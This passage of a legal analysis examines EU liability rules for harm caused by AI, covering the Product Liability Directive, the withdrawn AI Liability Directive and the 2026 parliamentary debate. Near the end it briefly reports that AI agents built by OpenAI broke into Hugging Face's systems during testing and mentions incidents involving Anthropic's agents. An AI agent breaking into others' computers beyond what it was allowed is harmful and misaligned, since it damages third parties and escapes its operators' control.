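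The manufacturer could then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the design did not cause 75% of the injuries. German law normally requires full proof of the opposite, and a 75% probability would hardly be enough. All 80 patients might therefore recover their full loss, although the design harmed only 20 of them. Courts may resist that outcome by reading "typical" narrowly. The directive does not settle how strong a rebuttal has to be.

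### Whether Articles 13 and 14 are safety requirements

If Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are mandatory product safety requirements, a court will presume a defect once an injured person proves a breach of either. The directive does not name these articles, but Recital 46 gives good reason to include them. One example it gives of a breach that leads to the presumption is a product without the means to log its operation as the law requires. Article 12 of the AI Act imposes such a requirement on high-risk systems, and it belongs to the same set of requirements as Articles 13 and 14.

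As in the German dispute over protective norms, Article 14 is the easier case because of its stated purpose. A manufacturer could object that Article 13 concerns information for deployers rather than the product, but product safety law has long treated instructions as part of a safe product, as does Article 7 of the directive. The presumption should apply if the instructions don't mention a scanner on which the software fails, but not if they omit only the provider's telephone number, which is not required for the purpose of preventing missed tumours.

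The claimant's task is easier here than in that dispute, where the claim has to arise from the breach itself. The directive already provides a claim, and the breach only helps to prove one of its conditions.

A breach of Article 26 cannot trigger the presumption of defectiveness, because that article governs how deployers behave. For example, a hospital that assigns an untrained radiologist to oversee the software has not made the software itself unsafe.

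Wagner points out that the directive contradicts itself. Under Article 7, a product that lacks the safety required by law *is* defective, but under Article 10, a breach of safety law only creates a presumption that it is. He expects the Court of Justice to have to resolve this. It could apply Article 7 to rules that set a level of safety and Article 10 to rules such as the logging requirement, whose breach does not by itself make a product more dangerous. A breach of Article 13 or 14 of the AI Act would then usually create a presumption of defectiveness, which the manufacturer could rebut by showing that the system was safe anyway.

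The AI Act's high-risk duties cannot help injured people until those duties apply, and systems marketed before then may remain permanently exempt. A passer-by injured by a pressure controller sold in 2027 could therefore have a claim under the new liability rules but never gain a presumption from the AI Act.

The patient can rely instead on the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which already applies and requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use as far as possible. A screen that hides the scan arguably breaches that rule. In the pressure controller case, the passer-by would have to find a national safety rule or prove the defect in another way. A court can also find that people are entitled to expect a working override whether or not Article 14 applies, although the manufacturer will answer that the legislators chose to postpone that requirement.

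### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving one of the grounds in Article 11. Compliance with the law is a defence only if the manufacturer shows that a legal requirement caused the defect, which is rare.

A more useful defence is that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, but the directive largely removes this defence for software. The manufacturer cannot use it if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control, and the manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the software was accurate in 2027 and a faulty update made it worse in 2028, the manufacturer is liable.

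The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary update and did not cannot use this defence. This matters for models that become less accurate over time, for example because hospitals buy new scanners that produce different images. If the manufacturer supplies the update but the hospital does not install it, recital 51 suggests that the manufacturer is not liable for harm the update would have prevented. The patient would then have to sue the hospital for negligence.

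The development-risk defence applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. AI companies probably cannot rely on it just because nobody predicted what a model did, since the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what the company knew. Developers have long known that models can fail on data unlike their training data, even if they could not predict the failure on one patient's scan. Recital 32 also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

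The defence is narrower still for a manufacturer that controls updates, because knowledge gained while it controls the product can also count. If researchers discover in 2029 that a type of model misses tumours in dense tissue, a company still updating such a model can no longer claim that the defect was undiscoverable. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer succeeded with this defence in Germany.

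Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and may introduce new ones for specific products. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, and Hungary limits it for medicines. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), which it sent to parliament in February, keeps the defence.

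### The patient's claim

Suppose the hospital bought its software in 2027, and an update in March 2028 raised the miss rate from 5 to 15 in 100. In April the software missed the patient's tumour, the radiologist accepted the result, and the cancer spread. An earlier diagnosis would have prevented €100,000 of harm.

The patient sues the software company. The patient's worsened disease is a personal injury, and the software is defective because it performs far below its declared rate. Missed tumours are typical of that defect, so the court presumes that the defect caused the injury unless the company shows that the older version would also have missed this tumour. The company cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale, because its own update caused it.

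The manufacturer will argue that the radiologist had the scan on the screen and should have seen the tumour. Under Article 13(1) of the directive, when a defect and another person's act or omission both cause the damage, the manufacturer is still liable to the injured person for all of it. Only the patient's own fault can reduce the compensation, for instance if they ignored a letter calling them back for a second scan.

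The patient can therefore claim the full €100,000 from the company, which may then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. If the hospital was careless too, the patient can sue both but can be compensated only once. Under this rule, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the patient by blaming the overseer.

If the radiologist did not look at the software's result and would have missed the tumour without it, the defect did not cause the harm and the company is not liable. The logs may show whether the radiologist looked at the result, but the hospital may have deleted them after six months. The company has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so there is no presumption of defect if it lawfully deleted its logs, but there is one if the system was never able to keep the required logs.

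The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The claim also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge.

Without the faulty update, the patient might receive no compensation. An AI system that misses a faint tumour is probably not defective if its error rate is reasonable, and if a careful radiologist also missed the tumour, a negligence claim fails too.

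### The passer-by's claim

Product liability covers the passer-by's injuries and damage to their phone, even if they also used the phone for work. The manufacturer is the supplier of the pressure-control system, or the gas company if it developed the system itself.

A pipe that explodes in normal operation looks like an obvious malfunction, which recital 46 illustrates with an exploding glass bottle. But the court presumes a defect only in the product that malfunctioned, and nobody can tell from the street whether that was the pipe, the sensor or the software. The passer-by may need the incident report or an expert to make a claim against the software supplier plausible. Once the claim is plausible, disclosure and the rule on excessive difficulty can help.

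If the sensor sent a false reading, its manufacturer may be liable, but the software may also be defective. Under Article 7, the foreseeable effects of connected products are relevant to whether the software is defective, and sensors are known to fail. A system meant to keep gas pressure within safe limits should detect that one reading contradicts all the others. Since the system's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so also counts towards finding it defective. If both products are defective, the passer-by can claim the whole sum from either manufacturer.

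The supplier might object that the gas company never tested its sensors. As with the radiologist, this doesn't reduce the passer-by's claim.

In Germany, the passer-by would still do better to claim first against the gas company, which is strictly liable for its pipeline whether or not any product was defective. The directive leaves such national rules intact. A product claim becomes important if the damage exceeds the German statutory limit, since the directive allows no cap, or if the accident happens in a country without strict liability for pipelines.

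### Which products and which countries

The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products marketed after 9 December, and the old directive continues to apply only to those marketed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

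Most diagnostic software in use today therefore remains under the old rules, under which it is uncertain whether software is a product. A substantial modification can bring it under the new rules, because recital 40 treats the modified software as newly marketed when the change is made. Continuous learning can have the same effect. The directive also lacks the AI Act's exemption for later units of an old model, so an existing version that a hospital buys in 2027 should be covered by the new rules.

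Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most were late. Reed Smith counted three that had done so by the summer. According to Januschewsky, Germany's Bundestag passed the new act on 8 October and the law gazette published it on 27 October. Austria had published a ministry draft, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

| Progress | Member states |
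|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania, Germany |
| Draft law by summer 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Draft law since then | Austria |
| First steps by summer 2026 | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress by summer 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

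The status of some countries in the lower rows may have changed since the summer; Reed Smith expected Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt their laws in the autumn.

The national laws should be much alike, because the directive sets both a minimum and a maximum, but differences are appearing. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use milder wording than "excessive difficulties", which would make that presumption easier to obtain. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

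If a country is late in transposing the directive, an injured person cannot invoke it directly against a private company, because directives bind member states. A Spanish court, for example, would have to apply existing Spanish law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. It could probably read "product" to include software, but it would find it much harder to read in a duty to disclose evidence or a presumption that the old law does not contain. A patient who loses for that reason might bring a second lawsuit to claim damages from the state for its delay.

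## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the proposals to replace it

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, COM(2022) 496, to help people harmed by AI rely on breaches of the AI Act when claiming compensation. The directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and reduced what claimants had to prove about causation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In autumn 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether to bring it back.

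### Help with proof, but no new claim

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was meant to cover non-contractual, fault-based claims under national law. National law would still have defined fault and damage. A person refused a loan would therefore still have needed a protective norm to recover a purely financial loss in Germany, but not in France. Countries could also have kept rules more favourable to claimants.

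Within these limits, the proposal covered any kind of damage that national law compensates, including harm from discrimination, and both individuals and companies could have relied on it. It also covered claims against deployers, who are liable under the Product Liability Directive only if they count as manufacturers.

The Commission wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. It thought those harmed by AI found it especially hard to prove that someone's carelessness had led an opaque system to produce a particular output.

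### Court-ordered disclosure

Article 3 would have allowed a court to order the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence. An injured person could have applied for an order before suing if the company had already refused to disclose the evidence and the facts made a claim plausible. A bystander who did not know whether to blame the gas company or its software supplier could have found out before deciding whom to sue.

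During a lawsuit, the court could also have ordered companies that were not defendants to disclose evidence, if the claimant had first made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. A patient suing a software company could have used this rule to obtain the hospital's logs, which product liability law does not allow.

The court could have ordered only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have had to protect trade secrets. If a defendant ignored an order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. A gas company that withheld its maintenance records might then have had to prove that it had maintained its sensors.

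Under Article 3(3), a claimant could also have asked the court to order a company to preserve evidence, but only after suing. That might have been too late for logs that a hospital deletes after six months.

### The presumption of causation

A claim over an AI error often involves two causal links. Someone's carelessness leads to a wrong output, and the wrong output leads to harm. Article 4 would have let the court presume the first link, on three conditions:

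1. The defendant was at fault because it had breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, caused the damage.

Under the first condition, a provider's failure to file documents with an authority would not have helped someone with a physical injury. For providers of high-risk systems, only these breaches of the AI Act counted:

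- training or testing the system on data that did not meet the quality criteria;
- designing it in a way that did not meet the transparency requirements of Article 13;
- designing it in a way that did not allow effective human oversight under Article 14;
- failing to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- failing to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system immediately.

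The proposal named two breaches by deployers. One was failing to use or monitor the system according to the instructions, or to suspend it where appropriate. The other was feeding it data irrelevant to its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), a version adapted to the final AI Act, also covered data that were not sufficiently representative and listed failure to monitor or suspend the system as a separate breach.

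Neither version listed the duty to assign competent overseers, but the list for deployers was not exhaustive, and recital 26 allowed courts to consider other duties of care. A hospital that let an untrained radiologist oversee its software could therefore have been at fault for the purposes of Article 4.

The defendant could have rebutted the presumption by showing that its breach could not have caused the damage. In high-risk cases, it could also have avoided the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. A claimant who obtained disclosure under Article 3 could therefore have lost the presumption under Article 4. The Commission saw this as a reason for companies to document their systems well, but claimants who cannot afford an expert to interpret the logs would have little use for them.

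For AI systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. Article 3 did not cover those systems.

### A burst pipe under the proposal

Suppose the directive and the high-risk duties had both been in force when the gas pipe exploded. In its instructions, the provider told the gas company to test its pressure sensors every month. A sensor gave a false low reading, the software raised the pressure, and the explosion injured the passer-by. The accident happened in a country without strict liability for pipelines, so the passer-by had to prove fault.

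The passer-by asks the gas company for its logs, the instructions and the maintenance records, and the company refuses. The passer-by then shows a court their medical records and an official report that the pressure rose shortly before the explosion. The court finds a claim for damages plausible and orders disclosure. The records show that the company last tested the sensor eight months before the accident.

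The passer-by sues the company, which breached its duty to follow the instructions by missing tests meant to prevent accidents of this kind. It is also reasonably likely that a neglected sensor misled the software. The court therefore presumes that the missed tests led the software to raise the pressure. The passer-by does not have to explain how the software processed the reading or prove that a test would have revealed the fault.

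The company could still win by proving that the sensor broke an hour before the explosion, after the last monthly test would have taken place. It could also dispute that the pressure burst the pipe. If corrosion was the cause, the presumption would not help the claimant, because it does not cover the link between the output and the damage.

| Point in dispute | Who would have had to prove it |
|---|---|
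| The company missed the sensor tests | Passer-by, unless the company defied a disclosure order in the lawsuit |
| Missing them amounted to fault | Passer-by, under national law |
| This was reasonably likely to have influenced the output | Passer-by |
| This actually led the software to raise the pressure | Presumed, unless the company disproved it |
| The pressure burst the pipe | Passer-by |
| The explosion caused the injuries and losses | Passer-by |

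### When a person makes the decision

The directive would probably have helped the patient and the loan applicant much less than the passer-by. Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a human decision if the AI system had only provided information or advice that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. This exclusion could have applied to both the patient and the loan applicant, because a radiologist makes the diagnosis in the hospital and a credit officer may make the decision in the bank.

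This reasoning leaves out automation bias, which clinicians in the knee-scan experiment did not notice in themselves. A patient may know which radiologist missed the tumour and still be unable to prove that the software contributed to the mistake. The patient could have argued that recitals are not binding and that an output "causes" the damage when a radiologist simply accepts it, but it is uncertain whether a court would have agreed.

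The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) nevertheless used recruitment software as an example of how the directive would give victims access to evidence. The example fits an applicant whom the software rejects without anyone reading the application, but if a recruiter reads it and makes the choice, recital 15 suggests that the directive would not cover the claim.

The directive's presumption of causation was also poorly suited to failures of oversight, because it linked the breach to the system's *output*. If diagnostic software closes each scan it has cleared, the radiologist is less likely to notice a missed tumour, but the software would have missed it anyway. A pressure controller, by contrast, keeps producing outputs, so if an engineer would have stopped it after the first wrong one, the lack of a stop button can be a cause of the later ones. The inclusion of Article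 14 (human oversight) among the listed breaches would therefore have mattered most for systems that act continuously.

### The withdrawal

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, confirmed this in July and published the withdrawal on 6 October. It said there was "no foreseeable agreement" and promised to assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach (ITPro, *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). According to Stanciuc (2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*), the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

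Neither Parliament nor the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, had adopted a position on the proposed directive by February 2025. The European Parliament's timeline of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, shows that the Council had held only preliminary discussions. Parliament had waited for the AI Act before resuming work. Its lead negotiator, the German conservative Axel Voss, planned a draft report for June 2025 and a plenary vote for February 2026.

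But the Commission's pessimism was reasonable. In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the proposal (Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). Agence Europe also reported that Voss and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei had written to the Commission asking for an updated directive instead. In December 2025, the legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

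### Overlap, cost and 27 national laws

Opponents thought the directive unnecessary because the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already existed. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* argues that neither is a substitute. The AI Act sets rules for companies to avoid harm but does not settle who is responsible when harm occurs.

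The reply is right about the AI Act but only partly right about product liability. Someone injured by defective software is better off under the Product Liability Directive, which does not require fault and contains its own presumptions. The withdrawn proposal would have added most for claims against deployers and claims for financial losses or harm to companies. However, it excluded human decisions based on AI advice, which would have ruled out many of the claims against deployers.

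Centre-right MEPs also worried about the burden on business. In Vixio's *MEPs Challenge Commission On AI Overregulation* (2024), Andreas Schwab and Arba Kokalari stressed the need to balance safeguards with competitiveness. The presumption of causation could have applied only to companies at fault, so it would have been a modest burden on careful ones. Disclosure was a more serious concern, because a careful company might have had to search its files and protect its trade secrets before anyone had sued it.

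Supporters argued that common rules would help business too. Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss complained of "27 different liability laws" and suggested combining them. A company selling across the EU faces this problem because the law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies.

But the proposed directive would have let each country keep its own definitions of fault and damage, standard of proof and time limits for suing, and adopt rules more favourable to claimants. The Commission expected the proposal to add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the many national differences that would have remained.

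The better argument for the directive was that claims are hard to prove. Someone harmed by a system they have never seen cannot know whether the deployer followed the instructions for use. Disclosure before a lawsuit would have helped most with this, and it would also have shown some people that they had no claim.

### Strict liability for operators

In October 2020, Parliament asked the Commission for a stronger law. Its resolution, drafted by Voss, would have made operators of high-risk AI systems liable even when they were not at fault. The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators* gives medical care and self-driving cars as examples. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain other losses. For other AI systems, it would have presumed the operator was at fault.

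A 2025 study by Andrea Bertolini, who directs a research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI, found that neither the revised product liability rules nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI, and called for a dedicated strict liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* reports that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned the study.

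Strict liability would help a patient who has no claim under existing law because everyone was careful and the software performed as declared. It would also remove disputes over whether a rushed review or an unclear warning was the decisive mistake.

Making hospitals liable without fault only when AI is involved could discourage them from using software that saves lives. Suppose careful radiologists miss ten tumours in 100 without software and five with it, and each missed tumour causes €100,000 of harm. A hospital that has to pay for every miss involving AI, but not for careful human mistakes, would pay nothing without the software and €500,000 with it, even though the software prevents five missed diagnoses. Legislators could avoid this by making hospitals liable for missed tumours whether or not they use AI, but that would be a much larger reform of medical law.

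Strict liability is easier to justify when the person harmed is a bystander. The gas company chooses to run a dangerous network and can spread the cost of accidents among its customers, while the bystander can do little to avoid the danger. German law already imposes strict liability for pipelines, so an EU rule would mainly help in countries that do not.

It is less clear what strict liability should mean for a bank. If the bank had to pay €2,300 to each of the 9,500 good borrowers its system flagged, it would owe about €21.9 million. But banks may lawfully refuse loans and cannot avoid misjudging some people. The law would have to distinguish errors that deserve compensation from ordinary lending decisions, which would bring back many of the disputes that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

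Most businesses in the Commission's consultation considered strict liability disproportionate, while citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported it. In 2022 the Commission put off proposing strict liability because AI products that could endanger the general public were "not yet widely available on the market". It planned to reconsider five years after the deadline for member states to apply the directive, but the withdrawal cancelled that review.

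### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Liability does little for victims if the liable company cannot pay, so Parliament's 2020 resolution would have required operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance, much as drivers must. The Commission considered combining strict liability with compulsory insurance but also left this for the later review.

Insurers need data on past losses to calculate premiums, and there is little for new kinds of AI. A single faulty update can also cause many losses at once, for example by making software miss tumours in hundreds of hospitals in the same week. Insurers might respond with high premiums or low coverage limits, which small companies would find hardest to accept. A duty to insure would also give insurers some power over which systems companies can use.

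A compensation fund could cover cases where nobody has insurance or the victim cannot identify the responsible company. In a 2017 resolution on robots, Parliament suggested such a fund as a supplement to insurance. By 2020 it had rejected a publicly funded EU scheme. Motor insurance offers another model, in which a national body, usually funded by insurers, compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers.

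A fund like this would help a passer-by who cannot find out whether the pipe, the sensor or the software failed. But someone would still have to decide whether AI played any part, and careful companies would pay for harm caused by careless ones. If the fund could not recover its payments from the companies responsible, it would also weaken their incentive to prevent harm.

### A regulation for all software

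In September 2024, Parliament's research service published a study in which the law professor Philipp Hacker proposed replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability. He also wanted the rules to cover general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, Hacker criticised the Commission for analysing too few options. The options he highlighted included strict liability with caps and a full but rebuttable reversal of the burden of proof.

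A regulation applies directly in every EU country, so victims would not depend on governments to pass national laws on time, as they do under the Product Liability Directive. Covering all software would also avoid disputes over what counts as AI. If a program misses a patient's tumour, the injury is the same whether the program used machine learning or hand-written rules.

The main difficulty is political. The Commission noted in 2022 that countries are reluctant to coordinate reforms of private law, where they have long traditions of their own. A regulation for all software would interfere with those traditions more than the modest directive that the Commission thought countries would not accept. The regulation would also have to fit with product liability rules that already cover software.

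### Leaving it to national courts

For now, national courts have to decide the questions that existing laws do not settle. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the American law professor Anat Lior argues that courts can often assign liability without examining how a system works. If an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

Her argument is stronger for the exploding pipe than for the missed tumour or the refused loan. Running a red light suggests that a driver was careless, but a careful radiologist sometimes misses a tumour and a careful lender sometimes refuses a good borrower, so the bad result alone is weak evidence of fault in those cases.

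Courts can adapt their rules on evidence to such cases, and may do so more sensibly than legislators who have to predict the technology. But courts can do this only when someone sues, and if people don't sue because they can't get the evidence, few judgments will develop the law. The first claimants also bear the cost of finding out what the law is.

### The debate of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission has also been looking into incidents involving Anthropic's agents. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how these events revived calls for liability rules. At a summit in Dublin in October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

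Parliament debated the matter on 22 October. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a "big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She argued that AI companies should be liable, just as a manufacturer is liable if its phone charger explodes. Kokalari accused the Greens and Socialists of living on "a completely different planet" and replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

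The Product Liability Directive already treats software like a phone charger when it injures someone, which weakens the comparison with a charger. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act contains no right to compensation and its high-risk duties do not yet apply. Benifei made the point about compensation in his interview with Jahangir, reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

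Voss, who drafted the 2020 resolution, proposed an international inspection regime for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with pre-market testing, incident reporting and liability requirements. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "big reluctance" in the Council and expected no early agreement. He said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

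The withdrawn directive would have been of limited use after the incidents that revived the debate. An agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, so Article 3 would not have given the victim access to the developer's records. The presumption of causation could have applied, but only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The Product Liability Directive does not help either, because companies cannot claim under it and it covers only products already on the market or in service. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing addresses a gap that would largely remain if the old directive were revived.

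The debate has since spread to chatbots. *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (Renew Europe, 2026) covers a seminar held by Parliament's liberal group and describes gaps in the laws that protect children online. Parliament's resolution of 12 November concerned a different subject, the use of AI in democratic processes and public administration, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, deals with practices such as manipulative and addictive design, according to Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*.

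Only the Commission can propose a new liability law. Parliament can formally request one, as it did in 2020, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. As of December 2026, the Commission has not proposed a successor to the directive.
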